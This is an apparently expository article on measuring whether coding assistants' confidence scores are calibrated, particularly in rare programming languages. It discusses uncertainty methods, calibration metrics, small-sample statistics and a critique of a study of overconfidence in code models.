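Code-MUE counts a program that fails a syntax check as unlike all the others, so 100 programs with Python loops that the compiler rejects would correctly produce maximum uncertainty. But in many interpreted languages, calling a function that doesn't exist causes an error only when the program runs. If all 100 programs make that call, they all stop with the same type of error, and Code-MUE reports perfect agreement. Anyone using it in a rare language should therefore check separately whether the programs run without errors.

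*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) draws its samples from several different models and groups them by their outputs. This helps if the models make different mistakes. It may help less with mistakes carried over from Python, because all of the models learned from large amounts of it.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its code is to be right. This takes one short extra call, or none if the same prompt asks for both the code and the confidence. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) has the model add a line with a number between 0 and 1, uses the last number if there are several, and treats the score as missing if there are none. Bouchard's group used a scale with six levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Many programs tie on a scale like this, and tied programs can't be ranked against each other. An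 agent can also be asked the same question, before or after it works on a task.

A finer version is to ask the assistant whether the code is correct, true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. This again requires token probabilities, but only for one token. In Bouchard's Python tests, this score had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 for the six-level scale.

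Examples can also help. In 2024, Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 five earlier code completions, each marked as right or wrong, before asking the true-or-false question about a new one. They measured the result with a skill score, the improvement over always stating the average pass rate. The score was −0.15 without examples, fell further with five random examples, and rose to 0.08 with five examples similar to the new completion. To do this, a team needs a stock of past completions with known results, which it probably lacks for a language it rarely uses.

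Studies of general questions disagree on whether asking a model for its confidence works better than reading its token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which cites these studies, shows that which method does better can depend on how they are compared, even for identical answers. One of the cited studies found token probabilities better for less common questions, which would favour them in rare languages if the result carries over to code. Another reason to distrust stated confidence in rare languages is that the code and the rating come from the same training, so a model that has just called a nonexistent function may well rate the call as correct.

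Models may be better at comparing their confidence on two questions than at rating it on one. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) presents a model with many pairs of questions and asks which question in each pair it is more confident of answering correctly. It then turns these choices into confidence scores with methods used to rank chess players. The scores beat direct ratings, and for most models they also beat checking whether repeated answers agree.

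*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* applies the idea to coding questions. Every question starts with 1,000 points, and each comparison is a match between two questions, *i* and *j*. Before the match, the expected chance that *i* wins is

P(*i* wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*_j − *S*_i)/*K*)),

where *S* is a question's current number of points and *K* is a constant. If *i* wins, it gains *K* × (1 − P) points and *j* loses the same number. In a first match, P is 0.5, so *K*/2 points change hands. An upset later on moves more points than an expected win.

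Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 100 questions make 4,950 pairs. The scores are also relative, because the study rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 100, whatever the pass rate. If a model could solve only one of 100 Gleam problems, some Gleam problem would still get a confidence of 100. The method can show which problems to check first, but the scores need correcting against real results before anyone reads them as probabilities.

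### Using a second model as judge

A second model can read the task and the program and estimate the chance that the program passes. This requires one call per program and no access to the first model. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) included two such scores in their tests of small open models. The scores' AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.63.

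A stronger judge might do better, but like the model that wrote the code, it was trained on few examples of a rare language. It may accept an invalid Python-style call because it looks familiar, or reject correct code because the syntax looks odd. A team can test for this by giving the judge programs in that language already known to be right or wrong.

### How well the scores work

Rathnasuriya and Yang report the least encouraging results. They computed 17 scores, including token probabilities, entropies, agreement between samples, and the two judge scores, for programs by four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder). On two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the best score for each model and problem set had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70. Which score was best varied by model and problem set.

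On BigCodeBench, two models were more confident in programs that failed than in programs that passed. CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones, and Qwen's was 0.920 and 0.897. The gap was larger when only the least probable tenth of the tokens was counted. For each model, none of the 10% of programs in which it was most confident passed.

This result may reflect something specific to the BigCodeBench tasks. Qwen passed only 8% of them and DeepSeek-Coder passed 21%, even though the two did about equally well on the short problems. Repetitive or badly formatted answers, for example, may have made programs both predictable and wrong. Still, an evaluator who selected code by average probability would have selected only failures.

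Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried to find out what changes overconfidence:

- **Instruction tuning** raised confidence in failing programs. In OpenCoder, their average token probability rose from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in AUC. In DeepSeek-Coder the AUC improved, but only from 0.44 to 0.57.
- **Recalibration** made the scores look much better without making them more useful. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, the mean squared error of the confidence fell from 0.459 to 0.248. But CodeLlama solved 46% of these problems, and stating 46% for every program gives an error of 0.46 × 0.54, which is also 0.248.
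- **Abstention prompts** told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". In the example they show, OpenCoder had to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and it wrote a program for the sum of two squares instead of abstaining. They report the same tendency in the other models but give no rates.

Spiess and colleagues had seen similar problems in models that are now obsolete. When GPT-3.5 completed single lines, the product of its token probabilities was closer to the real pass rate than their average was, but it was much further off when the model wrote short functions. After recalibration, many of the confidence scores also moved to about the average pass rate.

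Larger models and better methods give higher figures. The ranges below cover the five models in Bouchard's tests.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Functional entropy, 10 extra samples | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Stated confidence, six levels | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
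| Probability of "True" | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

Part of the advantage in Python probably comes from the tasks. The Python problems come from programming contests and range from easy to very hard, so a score that only detects difficulty can do well. The Java problems are translated MBPP exercises, and even functional entropy did no better on these than the best scores in Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests. Bouchard's group suggests that Python also benefits from richer training data and that SQL's rigid syntax makes tokens predictable whether or not the query is right. The group can't separate these explanations with its data because it used different problems for each language.

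*Code Is More Than Text* gets its best results by combining three scores. The first is the average of the five highest token entropies. The second is the similarity between ten plans that the model writes in ordinary language for solving the problem. The third is the share of ten tests, also written by the model, that its program passes. The method ranks the programs on each score and takes a weighted average of the ranks, with weights of 0.2 for entropy and 0.4 for each of the others. Averaged over five models, the AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best older method for each model.

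Most of the gain comes from the tests, which reach an AUROC of about 0.75 by themselves. On MBPP with one of the models, removing the tests lowered the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, whereas removing the plans lowered it by 0.009 and removing the entropy by 0.002. The tests are also fairly fast, taking 3.1 seconds per problem on HumanEval, compared with 2.3 for the entropy score and 6.6 for the plans.

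The method's value in rare languages is hard to predict. The study evaluated the entropy score in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, where it reached 0.63 to 0.69, but left out the tests because running code in four more languages was too complicated. The plans would probably add little because they contain no code. The model could produce ten matching plans for a Gleam program and still be unable to write it. The tests should catch any program that doesn't compile, but a test written in Gleam may also be broken and would then count against a correct program.

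### When the vendor hides token probabilities

Ren and colleagues note that vendors of the most capable models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, typically withhold the hidden states and often the token probabilities too. That rules out the methods in the first two groups, but agreement between samples still works. In their tests, Code-MUE had an AUROC of 0.90 on MBPP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, for which token probabilities were unavailable.

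Generating the samples takes most of the running time. With 100 samples, it took 93% of Code-MUE's total, and executing the programs took almost none. Using 25 samples instead of 100 cut the total time by about 60% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.77, but with five samples it dropped to 0.64. Functional entropy needs fewer samples. In most settings, its AUROC with five was within 0.02 of its AUROC with ten. For a rare language, it is reasonable to compile every sample first, discard those that fail, and compare the behaviour of the rest. If few samples compile, that is also a reason to doubt the program the developer already has.

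If the code can't be run, for example because it depends on a private database, a developer can estimate the probability of "True" by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly. If the model answers "True" 14 times out of 20, the estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1. Each answer is one word long, so this takes much less computation than generating 20 programs. However, it can't detect an error if the model consistently answers "True" for the incorrect code.

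Whichever score a team chooses, Rathnasuriya and Yang advise against reusing a threshold for another model or another kind of work.

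## Scoring calibration language by language

An evaluator checks whether confidence scores are calibrated by comparing them with how the code turned out. The evaluator has to define success, because a program can compile but fail its tests, and a developer may still accept it into a project.

### Choosing the outcome

Suppose an assistant writes 100 programs in a rare language, of which 60 compile and 30 pass all their tests. A confidence of 60% for every program is calibrated if success means compiling, but 30 percentage points too high if it means passing the tests. Compiling is the easiest outcome to record, but in languages such as Lua it is weak evidence that a program works, because a call to an invented function fails only when the program runs.

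Most studies use tests to judge whether code is correct. Spiess and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, an exact match with the line a human had written. Of GPT-3.5's one-line Python completions, 33% passed the tests and 24% matched exactly. About half of the passing completions differed from the original line, and 7% of the exact matches failed because some tests depended on factors such as network conditions. Without recalibration, the confidence scores were well calibrated only for exact matches in line completion, and poorly calibrated for passing tests.

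When a study measures calibration on security, the prompt has to ask about the same outcome that the study scores. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* asked models to rate their confidence that their Python code worked and, separately, that it was secure. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the average gap between confidence and results was about 0.77 for working code and 0.25 for secure code. But the security prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, while the study counted code as secure only if it passed those tests and also withstood an attack. If half of the programs work and 80% of those are secure, a perfectly calibrated model would answer 80%, but only 40% of all the programs would count as secure, so the model would look overconfident by 40 percentage points.

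An editor can easily log whether a developer accepts a suggestion, but acceptance only shows that the developer believed the code was right, and in an unfamiliar language that belief may be wrong. If the editor displays the model's confidence, a high number may also make the developer more likely to accept. A confidence score calibrated to acceptance could therefore be far higher than the probability that the code is correct.

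The evaluator also has to decide how to score missing answers. In one experiment, *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) left out answers without extractable code. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B then had a pass rate of 91%, because most of its failures were answers with no usable code. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-choice questions, scores refusals as random guesses at 25% confidence, since leaving them out would make models that refuse hard questions look better. Code generation has no equivalent of this 25% chance of guessing correctly, so the simplest rule is to count missing code as a failure and report how often it happened.

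### What the pooled scores miss

In this example, an assistant passes all tests on 810 of 900 Python tasks (90%) and 30 of 100 tasks in a rare language (30%). It gives every answer a confidence of 0.84, which equals its overall pass rate.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and pass rate:

ECE = Σ_m (*n*_m / *n*) × |acc_m − conf_m|

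Here *n* is the total number of answers, and bin *m* contains *n*_m answers with a pass rate of acc_m and a mean confidence of conf_m. All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where the pass rate and the mean confidence are both 0.84, so the ECE is 0. But the assistant is underconfident by 0.06 in Python and overconfident by 0.54 in the rare language. The two errors cancel because there are nine times as many Python tasks as rare-language tasks.

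The Brier score avoids bins by taking the squared error of each answer:

Brier = (1/*n*) × Σ_i (*p*_i − *y*_i)²

where *p*_i is the confidence and *y*_i is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. At a confidence of 0.84, a passing program adds 0.16² = 0.026 to the sum and a failing one adds 0.84² = 0.706. The average over all 1,000 answers is 0.134.

If a program's real chance of passing is *q* and the assistant reports *p*, the expected squared error is

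*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only if *p* = *q*, so an assistant gets the best expected score by reporting the real chance. The second term doesn't depend on the confidence. It is 0.25 when half of the programs pass, 0.21 at 30% and 0.09 at 90%, so Brier scores can't be compared directly between languages with different pass rates. Very low pass rates make a score look good. For example, Rathnasuriya and Yang report a Brier score of 0.061 for CodeLlama's recalibrated token probabilities on BigCodeBench, where 6.5% of its programs passed.

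The skill score corrects for this by comparing the Brier score with that of a constant forecast. If *r* is the pass rate,

skill = 1 − Brier / (*r*(1 − *r*)).

The skill score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always stating the pass rate, and negative for anything worse. After recalibration, CodeLlama's skill score was about 0.001. Small positive values can still be useful. According to Spiess and colleagues, the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

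| | Python | Rare language | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pass rate | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.094 | 0.502 | 0.134 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.134 |
| Skill score | −0.04 | −1.39 | 0 |

The skill score has its own weakness in very rare languages. If an assistant solves 1% of the tasks and always reports 10% confidence, its skill is −0.82. At a pass rate of 50%, the same nine-point gap gives a skill of −0.03. If no program passes, the formula divides by zero. Below a pass rate of a few percent, the plain gap between confidence and pass rate is easier to interpret.

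The score with the better ECE can also have the worse skill. Campos and colleagues recalibrated the token probabilities of Qwen3-Coder on Python contest problems. A simple correction gave an ECE of 0.050 and a skill of 0.278. A correction that also used properties of the program, such as its length, gave a worse ECE of 0.079 but a much better skill of 0.425. Spiess's group leaves out the ECE of recalibrated scores when the skill is below 0.05, since recalibrated scores that barely vary have an ECE near zero.

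### Skill that comes only from the language

Suppose the evaluator now replaces the score of 0.84 with each language's own pass rate, 0.90 for Python and 0.30 for the rare language. The scores are then calibrated in both languages, and the pooled Brier score falls from 0.134 to 0.102. Pooled skill rises from 0 to 0.24, almost five times the German weather service's minimum, and pooled AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.70. But every program in a language still gets the same score, so within each language the skill is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

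Hamill and Juras (2006) describe this problem in weather forecasting. In *Measuring forecast skill*, they warn that scores computed over many places and dates can mislead if the event being forecast is more common in some of them than in others. Their slides on the same work say that the forecast gets credit for skill it doesn't deserve. For example, a forecaster who knows only that deserts are drier than coasts would look skilful on a test that pooled the two, even without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one in either place.

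"Undeserved" is a little harsh for coding assistants. A team that reviews code in both languages benefits from a score that helps it decide to review the rare language first. But a developer who works only in that language gets no such benefit, and the pooled figure of 0.24 doesn't show this difference.

Recalibration within a language usually can't help that developer rank programs either. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Rathnasuriya and Yang point out that a correction that always maps higher scores to higher scores leaves the answers in the same order, so a team that keeps, say, the top half will keep the same answers as before. They studied models that classify code rather than write it. In one case, recalibration cut the ECE from 72% to 0.1%, but the score remained clearly worse than others at separating right from wrong predictions. An evaluator therefore needs both a ranking measure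 and a calibration measure, each computed within each language.

### A calibration error for each group

The group average squared calibration error, or gASCE, puts the language into the formula. It appears in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), and Campos and colleagues apply it to code. For a group *g*, such as all answers in one language,

gASCE(*g*) = Σ_m (*n*_gm / *n*_g) × (acc_gm − conf_gm)²

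where every quantity is computed from that group's answers alone. In the example, it is 0.06² = 0.0036 for Python and 0.54² = 0.29 for the rare language. The square root is easier to read. Campos's group reports 0.556 for Qwen3-Coder in Rust before recalibration, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 75 points. Squaring removes the sign, so gASCE doesn't show whether the assistant is over- or underconfident. Like ECE, it is also zero for a constant score that equals the language's pass rate.

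Multicalibration requires a small gASCE in every group, but it allows smaller groups a larger error. The limit is α / P(*g*), where α is the permitted error and P(*g*) is the group's share of all answers. With α = 0.05, a value Campos's group uses in one of its algorithms, the limit for the rare language is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. Its error of 0.29 is within the limit, so the assistant counts as multicalibrated despite being overconfident by 54 points in that language. A language with less than 5% of the answers always passes, because its limit is above 1 and gASCE can't exceed 1. The leniency makes sense statistically, since small groups give noisy estimates, but it makes the test least strict for rare languages, where this evaluation most needs it to be strict. An evaluator should apply the same limit to every language, or give each language the same number of tasks.

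*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) deals with the noise more directly. It divides each group's calibration error by the amount of error that chance would typically produce if the score were perfectly calibrated,

τ_g = (1/*n*_g) × √(Σ *p*_i(1 − *p*_i)),

and reports the largest result. In the example, τ is 0.012 for Python and 0.037 for the rare language. Dividing the gaps by these values gives about 5 for Python and 15 for the rare language, so neither gap is likely to be an accident. This ratio shows how sure an evaluator can be that a gap exists, and it grows with the number of tasks. The size of the gap still has to be reported next to it.

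### How many tasks are enough

Few rare languages have 100 good test tasks. If an assistant passes 12 of 30 tasks, its pass rate is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives 40% plus or minus about 18 points. At the same pass rate, halving that margin takes four times as many tasks. McEval's roughly 50 tasks per language give a margin of 14 points, and McEval-Hard's 227 tasks give a margin of 6 points. A margin of 5 points takes about 370 tasks.

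The usual interval is also slightly too narrow in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known pass rates and found that, with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When every answer fails, the interval shrinks to nothing, as if the evaluator were certain that the model can never succeed. They recommend the Wilson interval instead. For an observed pass rate *r* and *z* = 1.96, it is

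(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If a model passes 12 of 30 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate is 25% to 58%. No model solved any of the 80 Whitespace problems in EsoLang-Bench, so the interval for each model is 0% to 4.6%. The SciPy library for Python computes the interval in one line of code. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely works about as well.

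Thirty tasks can be enough to detect severe overconfidence. If the assistant reports 84% confidence on each task and 12 pass, the 95% interval for its overconfidence is 26 to 59 percentage points. If it reports 50% and 12 pass, the evaluator can't tell whether it is overconfident. When confidence varies between tasks, the evaluator should subtract the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) from the confidence on each task and compute the interval from those differences.

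### Bins in small samples

Bins make the sampling problem worse. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant's confidence is always close to 40%, and 30 tasks in a rare language are sorted into ten bins of three. The pass rate in each bin can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the ECE will average about 0.23 even though the true error is zero. With 900 Python tasks in ten bins and a pass rate of 90%, a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an average ECE of 0.025. The assistant would look nine times worse calibrated in the rare language because there are fewer tasks.

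Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed this bias in simulations based on image classifiers. With the usual 15 equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model appeared to have a large calibration error when measured on 200 answers. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. They also tested two other remedies. One subtracts an estimate of the error that chance adds to each bin, and it worked better for well-calibrated models. The other keeps adding bins until one more would make the pass rate fall from one bin to the next, and it worked better for badly calibrated models.

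The second remedy assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. This is risky for code, since two of the models Rathnasuriya and Yang tested on BigCodeBench were more confident in failing programs than in passing ones. For such models, the method may stop at a single bin and report only the average gap.

With 30 tasks, it is best to report overconfidence without binning, which is the same as using one bin and keeping the sign of the error. With 100 tasks, three to five bins of equal size are reasonable, and answers with identical confidence should stay in the same bin. Comparisons between languages need the same number of tasks per bin, which an evaluator can get by repeatedly drawing 100 of the 900 Python tasks at random. It also helps to count how many bins contain any answers, which *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* calls bin coverage,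 because a constant score fills only one bin.

### Repeated answers and translated problems

The 600 results from generating 20 answers to each of 30 tasks are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that if task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, a second answer per task cuts the variance of the average pass rate by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. After the first few answers per task, adding new tasks improves the estimate much more than adding answers to old ones.

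The security study's margin of error may be too small. It reports that 33.9% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were insecure code with a confidence of at least 0.8, plus or minus about 2 points. That is the margin for 2,000 independent answers, but the study used 20 answers to each of 100 tasks. If the answers to a task mostly succeed or fail together, the real margin could be as large as 9 points. The study also tried using the share of a task's 20 answers that passed as the confidence for each answer. This necessarily gave an ECE of zero, because the confidence was calculated from the results it was meant to predict.

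Translations of a problem are related in the same way. Miller examined MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems in ten human languages. Allowing for the links between translations made the standard error of the overall score 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The same correction applies to an average over programming languages. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes confidence intervals with this correction.

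Shared problems help when comparing two languages because the evaluator can subtract the rare-language result from the Python result on each problem and compute the interval from the differences. If results in the two languages have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated difference is half what it would be with different problems.

Translations of a problem also have to stay together when an evaluator splits the data into one part for fitting a correction and another for testing it. Otherwise the correction may predict success on the Racket version because the data used to fit it showed that the Python version was easy. Campos and colleagues therefore keep all answers to a problem, in every language, in the same part. The pass rates of 0.90 and 0.30 in the example above would also need to be tested on separate problems, because they were scored on the same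 tasks used to calculate them.

### What a report should state

- What counts as success, and the exact wording of the question if the model stated its confidence.
- For each language, the number of tasks, the pass rate with its interval, and the mean confidence.
- Overconfidence with its sign, the skill score and the AUROC within each language, next to any pooled figures.
- The number and type of bins, and any correction for small samples.
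- How many answers lacked code or a confidence score, and how the evaluator counted them.
- The number of answers per task, and whether repeated answers and translations stayed together in the intervals and data splits.

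## Whether confidence falls along with accuracy

A coding assistant's accuracy can be 50 points or more lower in a rare language than in Python. If its confidence fell by as much, the developer would at least get a warning. The broadest test of whether confidence falls with accuracy is *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (Microsoft Research, October 2025), which covers 37 programming languages and reports that models are more overconfident in rarer ones. This is probably true, but some of the published figures don't measure overconfidence, and the correlations behind the claim can't show how far confidence falls.

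### The Dunning-Kruger study

The title refers to the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who reported in 1999 that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. The Microsoft researchers looked for this effect by comparing each model across languages and by comparing strong models with weak ones.

The study's multiple-choice questions are based on CodeNet, a public collection of programming problems and solutions. They cover writing, understanding and repairing code, as well as facts about syntax, such as which kinds of variable begin with a dollar sign in Perl. Most languages have 1,000 questions, but some of the rarer ones have far fewer, such as Racket with 145 and Ceylon with 90. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Phi-3 and Phi-4 from Microsoft, Mistral 7B, and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters.

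With each answer, the model output a number between 0 and 1 as its confidence. In separate prompts, it chose between pairs of questions, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the chess-style confidence scores. For each language, they then subtracted the share of correct answers from the mean confidence.

The models were more overconfident in languages where they did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. The small models Mistral and Phi-3 were overconfident, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its results. The study also found that overconfidence tended to rise with a language's rarity. The Spearman correlation between the two, which measures how well two orderings agree and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.797 with GitHub's popularity ranking, 0.741 with TIOBE's and 0.683 with the ranking of the engineering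 society IEEE.

Multiple-choice questions make a rare language easier for the model, because the correct function name is among the options, so the model can't invent one, and guessing earns some points. The researchers therefore also tested code generation in eight languages (Ada, C#, C++, Dart, Elixir, Prolog, Python and Swift) and found a correlation of 0.734. They call the effect much weaker in code generation, although 0.734 is only slightly below the 0.775 they report for multiple choice. They don't say which two quantities they correlated, and with only eight languages, a correlation of that size is borderline significant.

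### How far confidence drops for each point of accuracy

Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it rises when accuracy falls and confidence stays the same. In the invented example below, three assistants each solve 90% of tasks in Python and 30% in a rare language.

| Assistant | Confidence in Python | Confidence in the rare language | Confidence lost per point of accuracy | Overconfidence in Python | Overconfidence in the rare language |
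|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 85% | 85% | 0 | −5 points | 55 points |
| Partial | 90% | 60% | 0.5 | 0 | 30 points |
| Tracking | 95% | 35% | 1 | 5 points | 5 points |

The tracking assistant is a little too confident everywhere, but its confidence falls as much as its accuracy, which warns the user that its answers have become less reliable. The flat assistant's confidence stays the same, so its user gets no warning. The fourth column shows this difference most directly by dividing the drop in confidence (0, 30 or 60 points) by the 60-point drop in accuracy.

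A correlation can't replace this ratio. Suppose that confidence depends on accuracy along a straight line,

confidence = *a* + *b* × accuracy,

where *b* is the ratio in the table. Then

overconfidence = *a* − (1 − *b*) × accuracy.

If *b* is below 1, overconfidence and accuracy have a correlation of exactly −1. A 60-point drop in accuracy adds 6 points of overconfidence when *b* = 0.9 and 60 points when *b* = 0, but the correlation is the same in both cases. Real data are noisier, but a correlation still measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large. A figure of 0.797 is compatible both with assistants that are slightly overconfident in rare languages and with assistants whose confidence doesn't change with rarity.

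To calculate the ratio of the drop in confidence to the drop in accuracy, an evaluator needs the mean confidence and pass rate in each language, preferably on the same tasks. With 100 tasks per language and pass rates of 90% and 30%, the 60-point drop in accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points. If confidence fell by 15 points, the ratio would be 0.25, with a range of roughly 0.21 to 0.31. The ratio is meaningless when two languages have nearly equal pass rates, because the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

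### Problems in the published figures

The pairwise scores can't be used to measure whether a model's overall confidence exceeds its accuracy. Each comparison only moves points from one question to another, so the average score is fixed, and the researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, the rescaled average is about 0.5 for every model. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly would look overconfident by 20 percentage points, and one that answers 90% correctly would look underconfident by 40, however well calibrated either model is.

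Across the six models, the line for pairwise confidence crosses the line for accuracy, and the researchers suggest that stronger models may become underconfident. Rescaling alone could produce that crossing. If the comparisons mix languages, pairwise scores can still show that a model is less confident in Ceylon than in Python, but not by how many percentage points.

Several tables in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* are supposed to correlate overestimation with accuracy, but they define overestimation as stated confidence minus pairwise confidence, which does not involve accuracy. The correlation is positive, at 0.775, so the difference was larger in languages where the models did better. The researchers conclude that stated confidence is unreliable where performance is high, which is hard to reconcile with their main finding.

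A simpler reading is that, if the pairwise average was about 0.5 in every language, the positive correlation means only that models stated higher confidence in the languages they were better at. In that case, their confidence fell at least a little in the languages they were worse at, though the table doesn't give the drop in points. In follow-up tests, the correlation rose to 0.921 for models trained further on a single language. The researchers infer that specialisation strengthens the effect, but this figure doesn't measure overconfidence either.

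The results for languages and for models are identical to the last digit, including a p-value of 1.797 × 10⁻⁸. That p-value fits a correlation of 0.775 over 37 languages. Over six models, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.07, so the figures for models were presumably copied from those for languages by mistake.

Even the correlations with rarity are hard to interpret. The table's heading refers to perceived performance, which is confidence, but the text refers to overconfidence. The p-values are also far too large for correlations calculated over 37 languages. The 0.0013 given for GitHub's ranking fits about 13 languages, and the other two p-values fit about 14 and 20. The rankings may leave out many of the rarer languages, in which case the correlations provide little evidence about Ceylon. The study's plots of stated confidence and accuracy for each language are better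 evidence.

### Regression to the mean

Psychologists disagree about whether the Dunning-Kruger effect in people has a psychological cause or is only regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly related, an extreme value of one tends to go with a less extreme value of the other. In languages where a coding assistant's accuracy is very low, its confidence will therefore tend to be less extreme, even if incompetence does not itself impair self-assessment.

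Suppose a model solves 50% of Racket tasks and no Gleam tasks. It can detect that both languages are rare, but not which one it handles better. If each language has the same number of tasks, the best it can do is state 25% confidence on every task. It is then calibrated over the two languages together, but overconfident by 25 points in Gleam and underconfident by 25 in Racket.

Chance can add to this effect, because overconfidence is calculated as stated confidence minus accuracy. Suppose the true pass rate is 40% in two languages and the model always states 60%. On 30 tasks each, it might pass 9 in one language and 15 in the other. It would then look overconfident by 30 points in the first and 10 in the second, although the true gap is 20 points in both. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 1.6 points, so chance matters little for most of the 37 languages.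 An evaluator with only 30 tasks per language can use half of them to rank the languages by accuracy and the other half to measure overconfidence.

The Microsoft researchers leave the cause open and list three possibilities: the same mechanism as in people, a different cognitive mechanism, or a purely statistical effect. They point out that some explanations for people, such as an overly positive view of oneself, don't apply directly to models. Another explanation, that learning a skill includes learning to judge how well one has performed it, might apply to both. They suggest training models in different ways to see whether skill and self-assessment improve together.

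Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, favour the statistical explanation for a similar pattern in general questions. They add that models also fail to detect gaps in their knowledge. The result is equally bad for someone working in Gleam whichever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. If a model can't tell how its accuracy differs between Gleam and Racket, a prompt asking it to be modest will lower its confidence in both, whereas test results from each language would show the difference.

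### Measured drops in confidence

Results from Michael's group give the ratio of change in confidence to change in accuracy that is missing for programming languages, though for a very different task. In their test, LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and minimum age, estimates the age at death, and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the real probability. For the one-year range, the 11 models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. From the one-year range to the 20-year range, confidence rose by 46 percentage points and accuracy by 82, a ratio of 0.56.

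Models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell for each point of accuracy they lost. The average drop was about 0.27 points for six ordinary chat models and 0.83 for five models that reason before answering. The drop was close to 0 for Claude Haiku 3, about 0.40 for GPT-4o, and 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are approximations, calculated by subtracting from 1 the overconfidence that the researchers report each model gained per point of difficulty.

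The difference between these ratios would matter a lot in a rare language. o3-mini solved 89% of the McEval-Hard problems in Python and 1% in MoonBit. If its stated confidence in Python were also 89%, a ratio of 0.83 would put its stated confidence in MoonBit at about 16%, low enough to warn most developers, while a ratio of 0.27 would put it at 65%.

The ratio for code could well be lower than in LifeEval. In LifeEval, the difficulty is clear from the question, because guessing within one year is obviously harder than guessing within 20. A request for a MoonBit function may look as simple as the same request for Python, so the model's confidence has to reflect how little MoonBit it has learned.

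Older models' confidence fell less as questions got harder. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on science questions at school, college and expert level. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.8% in school biology to 35.0% in expert chemistry, where its calibration error was 48.5 points. If that error was all overconfidence, its mean confidence fell from between 92% and 98% in biology to about 84% in chemistry, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points for each point of accuracy lost.

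GPT-4o's calibration error in expert chemistry fell to 16.1 points when it estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, then answered them in a separate prompt. Xu's group suggests that producing an answer interferes with judging it. A developer could request the same kind of estimate for ten small Gleam tasks before asking for any code, although the study didn't test programming.

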